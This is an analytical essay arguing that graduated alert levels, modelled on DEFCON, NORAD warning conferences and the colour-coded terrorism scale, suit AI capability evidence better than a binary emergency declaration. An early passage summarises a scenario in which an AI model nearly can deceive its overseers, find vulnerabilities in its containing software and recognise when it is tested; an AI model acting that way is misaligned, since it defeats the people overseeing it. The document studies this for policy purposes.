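# Graduated alert levels as an alternative to a binary AI emergency declaration

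## What alert levels do that a single emergency declaration does not

A government that learns an AI system has a dangerous capability, before the system has hurt anyone, can declare an emergency, do nothing, or raise an alert level. An alert level is a step on a fixed scale, which a named body announces so that others will change what they do. Armed forces, health agencies and volcano observatories all use such scales. A binary declaration has two states, emergency or no emergency, and declaring an emergency makes a whole set of powers available at once.

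Capability evidence consists of test results, incidents or research findings that show what an AI system can do before it has caused serious harm. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US federal government would cope with AI threats, describes a scenario involving such evidence. A developer's tests show that its newest model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The model can find new vulnerabilities in the software that contains it, and it can tell when it is being tested, so the next round of tests may be unreliable. In daily use it mostly behaves like a helpful assistant. The developer doubts its safeguards but expects a less careful competitor to overtake it if it holds back.

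An official who receives such a report knows of no victims and has only a rough idea of the odds of harm. Closing the laboratory might waste a great deal of money and useful research, but waiting for the first injury would lose the chance to prevent it. This has been a practical problem since the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The binary declaration in American law

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the obvious American example. Congress had already passed many laws whose powers take effect only when the president declares an emergency. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973, most of them of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). The Act was meant to rein in the use of these powers, but it largely left them in place and added a procedure for invoking them.

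Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Senator Bernie Sanders "declared" AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but his speech changed no law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The president must send the proclamation to Congress at once and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president does not have to meet any test first, and the Act does not define "national emergency" (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020, *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*).

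Elsea and colleagues, lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, found 117 sections of the US Code that a declaration can activate. A guide by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists 123 because its compilers counted differently. The powers have little in common. In March and April 2020, after declaring an emergency over Covid-19, President Trump used some of them to relax Medicare and Medicaid rules, call up military reservists and postpone certain payments to the government. During the 2019 border emergency, he used another to spend military construction money.

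An emergency declaration doesn't have to activate every power at once. The president must name the statutes he means to use, and he can start with two and add a third two weeks later. But no rule sets in advance which powers go with which degree of danger. The president makes every choice after the declaration, usually in a hurry.

Under the Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, a declaration can end in three ways. The president can proclaim the emergency over, Congress can pass a joint resolution ending it, or it lapses on its anniversary unless, in the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice continuing it. The lapse is a weak safeguard because a one-page notice is enough to prevent it. The joint resolution is weaker than Congress intended. The original Act let both houses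 end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. Congress had to change this after the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, and ending an emergency against the president's will now probably takes two-thirds of each house. The Act also directs both houses to meet every six months to consider a vote, but Elsea and colleagues found that before 2019 they had never met to do so under that deadline. When Congress voted to end the border emergency, the president vetoed the resolution.

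The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents were still renewing 24 emergencies that were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days into the hostage crisis in Tehran, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it on 3 November 2026 for a forty-eighth year. Other declarations ended sooner. The one for Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks, and Congress and the president ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, after three years. The list has no record that anyone ended or renewed the 2009 declaration on swine flu.

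An emergency that lasts for years is also convenient to use for later policies. In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. President Biden's executive order on AI amended it eight years later, and it was still in force in 2026.

Reformers have mostly focused on how long emergencies last. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants new declarations to expire within about 20 days unless Congress authorises them. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group POGO, would require the president to estimate in advance how long the emergency will last. The *ARTICLE ONE Act*, a June 2026 draft from Rep. Roy's office, would add more end dates to the law. These changes would make it easier to end an emergency, but an official with worrying test results and no casualties could still only declare an emergency or not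 declare one.

Evidence about AI capabilities often doesn't fit the concept of an emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency as sudden, unforeseen and of unknown duration, and quotes the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, who held that emergency conditions are too unstable or too rare to be "dealt with according to rule". But developers design tests for particular dangerous abilities, and where they can say beforehand what result would worry them, somebody can also write a rule for responding to it.

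In practice, American officials have had more than two options. In 2020, the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, and six weeks later the president declared both a national emergency and a separate disaster-relief emergency. Officials also have some powers under ordinary law without any declaration. There is now an intermediate option for AI too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a Trump administration framework that works as a de facto licensing system for AI models, although as of October 2026 the administration had not published it and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. These arrangements lack an agreed order, known in advance to the people who have to act on it.

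### The parts of an alert system

Any alert system has five parts, and most of the failures described in later sections occur because one of them is missing or badly made.

- The **trigger** is the observation or judgement that moves the system from one level to another.
- The **deciding body** has the authority to make the move.
- **Pre-planned measures** are actions assigned in advance to a level, so that raising the level sets them off.
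- The **audience** is whoever must act: soldiers, hospitals, AI companies, the general public.
- The **stand-down rule** is the condition or expiry date that lowers the level again.

The National Emergencies Act clearly defines who decides but is weak on nearly everything else. It sets no trigger for declaring an emergency, and the president chooses which of the available measures to use. Declarations are formally addressed to Congress and readers of the Federal Register. The rule for ending an emergency depends on the calendar rather than the danger, which can produce odd results. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 solely because of the dates on two renewal notices.

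Wasil and colleagues found other parts missing for AI. In their scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried about national security but do not know whom in government to tell, or when anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend a federal unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, regular drills, and preset "red-lines" or "triggers" for response plans. AI companies have worked most on triggers and measures. Many have a frontier safety policy, a published commitment to test for capability thresholds (stated levels of dangerous ability) and to apply set safeguards when a model reaches one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that these policies closely match the early phases of China's emergency framework, which runs from prevention through warning and response to recovery. The Chinese authorities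 were extending that framework to advanced AI but had not yet worked out concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning.

### Threat, severity and readiness

Two scales that both run from one to five can measure different things. A threat scale, such as the British terrorism levels, grades how likely a harmful event is. A severity scale grades how bad an event is or would be, as hurricane categories do using wind speed. A readiness scale, such as the American military's DEFCON, grades what people should be doing. Its level may rise for a grave but unlikely danger or a modest but almost certain one, and it may stay the same when nothing useful can be done.

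A capability threshold in AI mostly indicates severity. If a model passes the threshold for help with biological weapons, officials know how much harm a misuser could do with it. Whether anyone will try, and whether the safeguards would stop them, depends on who has access to the model and how well the developer protects it. Officials who confuse severity with likelihood will overreact to high capability or underestimate the danger when there is no known plot.

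Getting from threat and severity to readiness requires a further ingredient, the cost of acting.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple way of putting the three together. Suppose heaters costing 50 to run for a night would save a fruit crop worth 1,000 from frost. The grower should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. In general, if *p* is the probability of the event, *L* the loss that protection would avert and *C* the cost of protecting, it pays to protect when

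*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out much of the theory of forecasts' economic value in the 1970s, and in 1997 he and Richard Katz edited a book that builds on it. Murphy showed that a reliable probability forecast is worth at least as much to every user as a yes-or-no forecast, because users with different costs can each act at the probability that suits them. A government with several protective measures is in much the same position as several users, because each measure has its own costs and benefits and so becomes worth taking at its own probability.

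Suppose an AI danger could cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and three measures are available against it. Measure A, such as placing a team of inspectors at the developer's offices, costs 2 and averts 200 of the loss. Measure B, such as restricting who can use the model, costs 30 and averts 400. Measure C, such as a complete halt, costs 300 and averts another 400. The figures are invented, but it is common for early steps to be cheap and the last one very expensive.

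By the rule, step A is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1%, B when it exceeds 7.5%, and C when it exceeds 75%. A binary declaration that triggers all three together costs 332 and averts the whole loss of 1,000, so it is worthwhile above 33.2%. The table shows the expected gain over doing nothing, assuming the official takes only worthwhile steps.

| Chance of the harm | A alone | B alone | C alone | Graded response | Binary declaration |
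|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1 | −28 | −298 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8 | −10 | −280 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 10 | −260 | 28 | 0 |
| 33.2% | 64.4 | 102.8 | −167.2 | 167.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 98 | 170 | −100 | 268 | 168 |
| 80% | 158 | 290 | 20 | 468 | 468 |

At 10%, the graded response uses measures A and B and gains 28. The binary official rightly does nothing, because the full package costs 332 and has an expected saving of 100. At 50%, the binary official declares an emergency and gains 168, but the graded response gains 268 by leaving out the halt, which still costs more than it is expected to save. The gap is widest at 33.2%, where the full package breaks even. Above 75%, every measure is worth taking, so the two approaches give the same result.

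In theory, a graded response can never do worse than a binary declaration, because it includes only the measures with a positive expected gain, while the declaration triggers all of them, including any with an expected loss. The graded response does better only if the measures have different ratios of cost to benefit. If A, B and C all became worthwhile at 33.2%, a single declaration would do just as well.

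A graded response can be the right policy even when ninety out of a hundred alarms are false, provided each response costs little. If a hundred separate warnings each have a 10% chance of coming true, the graded response costs 32 each time, or 3,200 in all. In ninety cases, no harmful event follows the raised level. These are false alarms, and the official will be criticized for each one. In the other ten cases, A and B cut the loss from 1,000 to 400, which adds 4,000 and brings the total to 7,200. Doing nothing would have cost 10,000, and a full declaration every time would have cost 33,200.

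This is harder to apply to AI because *p* is hard to estimate. Forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes. When an official estimates 10%, the true figure might be 2% or 30%. Graded measures reduce the harm from such errors. If the true figure is 2%, taking A and B loses 20, whereas a full declaration loses 312. If it is 30%, A and B gain 148, whereas an official who trusted the 10% estimate and could only choose whether to declare an emergency would have done nothing. A limited first measure may also improve the estimate, because inspectors on site will learn things that the first test report left open.

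Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs. The example leaves this harm out of all three measures, and it is probably large for C. It is the strongest objection to the binary declaration, where the first step already makes every power available. It also applies to a graded scale, because a government that finds the low levels easy to announce may gradually move to higher ones, or may attach harsh measures to levels meant for weak evidence.

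### When grading gains nothing

In the calculations above, each measure does some good alone. Some measures don't, and those against theft of a model's weights, the files that hold everything it has learned, are a plausible example. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. If three sites hold copies, securing two may achieve almost nothing against a thief who can choose the third. Suppose A, B and C avert the 1,000 only when all three are in place. The only threshold is then the package's 33.2%, so an official who raises the alert two levels at 10% spends 32 for no benefit. The binary official does better because he takes no measures at 10%.

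Graduated levels can also lose their advantage when the danger rises quickly. If the chance of harm goes from under 1% to 80% in a day, it passes all three thresholds at once, and an official using graduated levels takes the same three measures at the same moment as one using a binary declaration. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario that moves roughly this way, in which an AI system makes AI research ten times faster and so speeds up the development of its own successors. Intermediate levels are useful only if the danger stays in them for some time, or if preparations already made at a low level make the later steps quicker.

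The advantage of graduated levels also depends on whether the deciding body can tell them apart. Suppose its tests cannot distinguish a 5% danger from a 50% one, and the two are equally common. The best it can do is treat both as 27.5% and take A and B every time, for an average gain of 133. That is still better than the full declaration, which would bring no net gain at 27.5%. But a single declaration that triggered only A and B would do equally well, because the improvement comes from leaving out C.

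The audience can also fail to tell levels apart, which does more harm. If companies and agencies respond to every raised level as though it were the highest, a warning at 10% incurs the full cost of 332 for an expected saving of 100, leaving the country 232 worse off than if the official had issued no warning. If they ignore the scale after repeated false alarms, the saving is zero at every level.

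## DEFCON: readiness levels for a closed military audience

Since 1 November 1959 the American military has graded its readiness on a five-step scale of defense readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, with DEFCON 1 the most serious. Until then each major command had its own terms. Planners recognised that so many separate directives could cause great confusion in an emergency, according to a declassified history from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* recounts that an air-defence exercise called Top Hand had already produced communication mix-ups. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, approved a single scale for all commands in August 1959.

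| Level | Name in exercises | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness with a closer intelligence watch |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Increased readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Further increase, one step short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness, with war imminent |

DEFCON is a readiness scale, in the terms of the previous section. Its levels are postures for use mainly between the Joint Chiefs and the commanders under them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, and they require nothing of civilians. Many people think of DEFCON as a public warning about how close nuclear war is. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) calls it a ranking of the perceived nuclear threat, a common but misleading description. When Canada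 and the United States agreed in October 1959 on how to raise NORAD's readiness in a political crisis, they treated a public announcement as a separate decision to make each time. Washington built a scale for the public, the colour-coded terrorism alert, four decades later.

The president and the defense secretary order DEFCON changes through the Joint Chiefs, and commanders can also raise the level of their own units. Smithsonian magazine counts four worldwide alerts (1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001) and at least a dozen limited ones. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, stood at DEFCON 4 for much of the Cold War. Only the American forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a fight over trimming a tree in the demilitarised zone.

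When the DEFCON level changes, each unit turns to a plan it already has. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) reproduces one SAC wing's checklist from 1964, which combined summaries of the DEFCONs with the duties of the command post and the assignments of aircraft and crews. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in Montana during the 1973 alert, told Smithsonian magazine that at DEFCON 3 he and his partner checked that the blast doors of their underground capsule were shut, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safes, and laid them on the console. They did this to save a little time later, and because an officer under stress might forget the combination to his padlock.

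Because the plans come as a package, a level can fit the danger poorly. By Blair's account, officials knew on 11 September 2001 that DEFCON 3 was a bad response to hijacked airliners, but it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The same order closed the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. Some recipients also don't know the scale. When the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* announced DEFCON 2 in January 1991, one officer looked in a spy novel to find out what it meant.

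### The alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973

Commanders raise readiness so that forces can act sooner, and governments also do it to impress an adversary. Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, examined the Cold War's three worldwide alerts with both purposes in mind. He points out that political leaders choose the level, but military organisations carry it out under plans and habits that the leaders may not know well.

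The first case began on 15 May 1960 in Paris, where Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had gone with President Eisenhower for a summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. An American U-2 spy plane had come down in the Soviet Union two weeks earlier, and Gates knew that Khrushchev would set conditions the next morning that seemed bound to wreck the meeting. Around midnight he asked for "a quiet increase in command readiness", without public notice if possible. He explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960) that he mainly wanted to check military communications while the country's leaders were abroad. He had told the president and the secretary of state beforehand, but nobody had consulted the National Security Council.

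The forces went from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Some commands went further than Gates had expected. In one or two places officers recalled off-duty pilots to put a couple more aircraft on alert, and Gates attributed this to commanders testing their own procedures under a broad order. Reporters were questioning him about it when he got off the plane home. By June a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, described a "world-wide military alert" and called a communications exercise then under way another one. Even a sympathetic senator referred to an "air alert" at the hearing, and Gates had to correct him.

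Gates told the senators that he had no sign of Soviet mobilisation and had not anticipated a surprise attack. According to the Arms Control Association, top officials worried that the Soviets might move against the United States or its allies. *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a list of alerts on the Disaster-Wise blog, describes the order as most likely a signal to Moscow. Americans still interpret the order in three ways, so Soviet officers watching at the time had little chance of recognising it as a communications check.

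During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US government wanted Moscow to notice its alert. Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2, its highest level ever, and other forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3, except for the nuclear forces in Europe. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, addressed his subordinates in an uncoded radio message that Soviet listeners could hear. In Smithsonian magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response*, a tail gunner at an Oklahoma bomber base recalls waking to find cooks and civil engineers guarding the alert building, some with carbines.

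Washington did not fully control what the Soviets might see. On 26 October a crew in California launched an Atlas missile over the Pacific in a test that had been approved before the crisis and that nobody had thought to cancel. Senior leaders did not know about it, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, lists this kind of organisational malfunction as one way the crisis could have become a nuclear war that neither government intended, because people at many levels of both militaries were making decisions.

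The October 1973 alert was meant as a warning to the Soviet Union. Israel had turned back an attack by Egypt and Syria, and American intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, perhaps to rescue a trapped Egyptian army. Late on 24 October, a small group led by Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide. Crews on Guam loaded B-52s with nuclear weapons. The news leaked almost at once, and the National Security Archive notes that the *New York Times* had to explain what a DEFCON was.

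No Soviet troops landed in Egypt, and most of the forces stood down on 26 October. That is weak evidence that the alert worked, since the fighting was ending anyway and Moscow may never have decided to intervene. The alert's drawbacks are easier to trace. At a New Hampshire base, the two-man crew of an FB-111 bomber received their secret war orders at seven in the morning. Until the aircraft was formally on alert, a rule presumably written without two-man crews in mind forbade either man to hold the orders unless another officer was present, so neither could sleep or go to the bathroom alone. By evening they had slept less than two hours in thirty-six, and the next logical step was to fly an unusually heavy aircraft to another airfield in bad weather.

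Leaders can also raise readiness without changing the DEFCON level. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he would do anything to end the Vietnam War. The orders, published by the National Security Archive, called for the highest combat readiness "consistent with no change in DEFCON" until American intelligence saw that the Soviets had noticed. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged the alert both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officers resisted or ignored some of the orders and carried out others more vigorously than intended, in ways that suited their own organisations. This suggests that the overreaction by some commands in 1960 was not just the result of one badly worded message.

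A rival can answer one alert with another, and each side then has real evidence that the other is preparing for war. In November 1983, a Soviet air army in Europe responded to a NATO exercise, Able Archer, by preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The American general Leonard Perroots saw the reports and decided not to raise his own side's readiness. *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (National Security Archive, 2021) records that he later wondered what might have happened if he had. A rule requiring American forces to match every Soviet alert would have denied him that choice.

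### How NORAD checked a missile warning

The military used three escalating levels of telephone conference, separate from DEFCON, to judge whether missiles were on their way. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described this system for the Senate after two false alarms in one week.

The lowest step, a missile display conference, brought together the duty officers of four command posts to look at ambiguous data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started measures to help forces survive an attack. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

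| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat, and duty officers sorted these out several times a day. Almost four thousand conferences at the lowest step led to four at the second, and none of the four involved an attack:

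- On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast picked up a falling rocket body and generated a false launch report. William Odom, a White House military aide woken at four in the morning, called the experience "chilling" (the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022)).
- On 9 November 1979 simulated data for a mass attack got into NORAD's live computers. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.
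- In March 1980 the Soviets fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, as White House memos released by the National Security Archive show.
- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip filled the screens at two command posts with missiles that did not exist.

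The last of these shows how the checks worked. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later more. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the attack shown varied from one command post to another.

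Starting engines on such thin evidence was deliberate, because a missile from a submarine might destroy the bombers on the ground within minutes, while a false start wasted some fuel and sleep. According to a Defense Department memo published by the National Security Archive, the bombers had to go to a higher alert on any warning, however unlikely it was to be real. Under the cost-loss rule, such a precaution is worthwhile even when the probability of attack is tiny. A nuclear strike was still many steps away, and each step required a decision by senior leaders.

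One measure did go off by mistake. Officers in the Pentagon already believed the data were false when they called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and tell everyone that there was no threat. They apparently had no better way under the procedure to give senior people the all-clear than to raise the alert. But moving up a step also triggered the measures tied to it, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

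NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the duty officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference, as Brzezinski's staff reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Joint Chiefs then barred military commands from moving forces on computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed them, according to a command history released by the National Security Archive. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack. It also installed a display of what it was sending out, as until then its own staff could not see the false warnings.

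Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that people had caught the machines' errors. They were less sure that controllers would recognise a real attack if it followed a burst of stray data, because they might miss it while looking for a computer fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that relations with Moscow in November 1979 were calm enough for operators to doubt the warning from the start. The same warning would have been harder to doubt in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

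### Borrowing the model for AI

DEFCON works as well as it does because it has few recipients, who are mostly trained and hold written orders for each level. An AI alert could have a similar audience, since only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and a limited number of officials would have to act. These companies and officials could rehearse, which the general public can't. A government should still expect news of an alert to get out, as it did with DEFCON in 1960 and 1973, and have a public explanation ready.

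Companies, however, are outside any chain of command. Even officers under orders did too much in 1960, and both too much and too little in 1969. A company told to "tighten security" will interpret the phrase to suit itself, so an AI alert level would need to define its measures more precisely than Gates did, down to who may copy a model's weights.

The missile conferences are probably the better part to copy. A single alarming test result could justify a quick, reversible step, such as a freeze on copying the weights, while more expensive measures waited for a different kind of evidence. The second source has to be independent of the first. On 3 June 1980 screens at two command posts showed missiles, but both displays depended on the same faulty equipment. Two laboratories running similar tests on a model that can recognise tests would have much the same problem. Hart and Goldwater also wanted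 to separate the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. AI evaluators could be separated in the same way from the officials who can restrict a model. Evaluators will often have days to check evidence where NORAD had minutes, but they will have far fewer routine cases to practise on than NORAD's thousands.

Raising an AI alert level could also provoke a rival, as raising the DEFCON level can. If Washington told American developers to lock down their laboratories and give the government early access to a new model, Beijing might be unsure whether this was a safety measure or the start of a military programme, and speed up its own work in case it was the latter. The kind of prior notice the two governments have discussed for AI incidents would help only if Beijing believed it.

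## The colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System

Unlike DEFCON, which is meant for a small group of trained officers, the Homeland Security Advisory System was meant for everyone, from federal agencies and police chiefs to companies and the general public. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) established the system in March 2002, with five colour-coded levels of terrorism alert.

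In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal officials repeatedly warned that more attacks might follow, and people complained that the warnings were too general to use. In response, Tom Ridge, who ran the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard system that December. The designers of the system drew on DEFCON and on the terrorism warnings of the Defense and State departments, according to *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen's detailed study of how it failed.

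| Colour | Name | Risk of terrorist attack | One of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Low | Rehearse the measures planned for higher levels |
| Blue | Guarded | General | Check communications with emergency command posts |
| Yellow | Elevated | Significant | Watch critical locations more closely |
| Orange | High | High | Take extra precautions at public events, or consider cancelling them |
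| Red | Severe | Severe | Close public and government facilities |

The definitions of the levels add little to their names. Officials had to consider how credible, corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was and how grave its consequences might be, but the directive did not link their answers to particular colours. An earlier federal plan from January 2001 had described in detail the intelligence that would trigger each level. The directive also defined "risk" as both the probability and the gravity of an attack, so the scale combined the two. The American Psychological Association criticised this and suggested grading them separately, so that yellow might mean a low probability of a very severe attack. It also pointed out that people interpret words like "high" and "severe" differently.

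At first the attorney general set the level, after consulting the president's homeland security adviser and other senior officials. In February 2003 Ridge, by then secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security, took over the job. The system was binding on the executive branch, except for military facilities, and voluntary for states, cities and companies. Heads of federal agencies had to write, fund and rehearse their own measures for each colour.

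The designers meant to fill this gap. An official who worked on the scale told Shapiro and Cohen that agencies and local governments had twelve months to say what they would do at each level, after which the White House would adjust the levels to get the actions it wanted. Most had more urgent work and never wrote the protocols, perhaps because each expected somebody else to do it. The scale therefore went into use without planned measures for most of its audience.

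### The record of changes

The Department of Homeland Security lists sixteen changes after the launch at yellow.

| Dates | Coverage | Level | Length | Main reason officials gave for raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Whole country | Orange | 14 days | A senior al-Qaeda operative's account of possible attacks on the 11 September anniversary |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 20 days | Reports of al-Qaeda planning against hotels, apartment buildings and other soft targets |
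| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 30 days | Attacks expected in response to the invasion of Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 10 days | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Whole country | Orange | 19 days | A large increase in threat reports around the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Orange | 101 days | "Unusually specific" information about targets |
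| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Mass transit | Orange | 36 days | Bombings in London |
| 10–13 August 2006 | Flights from Britain to the United States | Red | 3 days | A British alert over a plot against airliners |
| 10 August 2006–April 2011 | Other commercial flights | Orange | Over four and a half years | Possible remaining plotters and copycats |

Officials never used green or blue. The country as a whole spent 93 days at orange and the rest of the nine years at yellow. When officials lowered the national level, they usually mentioned that a date had passed: the anniversary, the end of the Hajj, Memorial Day, the winter holidays.

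It is hard to say how many of these were false alarms, because an attack that an alert deters looks the same as one that nobody planned. Shapiro and Cohen found that no alert up to mid-2007 had ended because police broke up a terrorist cell, although the White House cited the disruption of "potential terrorist operations" when it lowered the level in September 2002. Only the August 2004 alert had a public link to later arrests, in London, and nothing suggests that the alert caused them.

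### Persuading the people who pay

Washington could not order governors, police chiefs or factory owners to protect anything during an alert. Shapiro and Cohen argue that an alert in a federal system therefore has to persuade: whoever pays for the guards must come to believe that they cost less than the attack they might prevent. This is the cost-loss rule again, but each recipient applies it separately and has to guess the probability from the alert itself. By Bayes's rule,

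P(attack, given an alert) = P(alert, given an attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

The more false alarms people expect, the less an alert raises their estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1%, and officials raise the alert level before 80% of attacks but also in 5% of months without an attack. The chance of an attack after an alert is then 14%. If people come to think that officials raise the level in 30% of months without an attack, their estimate after an alert should fall to 2.6%.

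Suppose there are a thousand possible targets, an attack would cost the target's owner $100 million, and guards who could stop it cost $10,000 a month at each site. (All these figures are invented.) Under the trusted alert, each owner's expected loss is about $13,900, so guards are worth hiring, but under the distrusted alert it is about $2,600, which is less than the guards cost. If the distrusted alert named just fifty sites, each owner's expected loss would be about $52,000 and they would hire guards. But an owner who bears only a tenth of the damage, while neighbours and customers bear the rest, wouldn't hire guards even under the trusted alert to all thousand sites.

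A government can make an alert persuasive by earning the public's trust or by giving specifics about the threat. Shapiro and Cohen prefer trust because specific warnings may expose intelligence sources, and because owners of sites not named in a warning may relax just as the attackers look for an easier target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the American embassy in Jakarta and found it too well protected. But trust tends to decline even when alerts work, since the public rarely learns about the successes.

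For *Homeland Security* (2004), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined what information recipients of the alerts received. They sent questionnaires about the three orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004 to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. Twenty-six agencies and 43 states and territories replied. One of the 43 did not follow the system at all.

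Of the other 42 states, 35 said that the department had given them general information about the threat in March 2003. Only 8 had received information about particular sites or events, and 6 about timing. For the December alert, 15 received information about sites or events and 17 about timing, still fewer than half in each case. Sixteen of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states had learned of at least one change in the alert level from the news before the department told them. In May 2003 the media reported the move to orange before officials had decided on it.

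The alerts also changed less in practice than the colours implied. Ten of 24 federal agencies mostly increased existing measures, such as building patrols, and eight mostly carried on as before. States varied more. Sixteen of 40 mostly increased existing measures, six mostly added new ones, five mostly changed nothing and the rest did some of each. One local government took no action because nobody had told it of a specific threat. Another's emergency staff were too busy answering 911 calls. Some agencies and states complained of "code-orange alert fatigue" after more than a few days on alert.

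Nobody has a good figure for the total cost of the alerts. A think-tank director estimated $1 billion a week for the nation, and the U.S. Conference of Mayors estimated $69.5 million a week for cities. GAO distrusted both numbers. The director had divided a wartime appropriation by the number of weeks it covered, and the mayors had relied on replies from 145 of 1,185 member cities, which were given no guidance on what to count. Federal agencies seem to have absorbed their costs easily. In GAO's own data, which were also incomplete, their extra costs for the two spring 2003 alerts came to less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year.

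Local governments had more reason to complain. In states' claims to the federal government for the same two alerts, the local share ranged from about $2,800 in one state to about $28 million in another. Federal grants later covered some of this if the state could document it. One state estimated its costs for the first alert at $3.7 million but could document only $1.3 million.

Faced with bills like these and little information, local officials gradually stopped responding. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but took no such unusual measures for later ones. Utah also raised its state alert level for the first orange alert, then left it at yellow for later ones. Shapiro and Cohen call this evidence anecdotal, but it matches their model's prediction.

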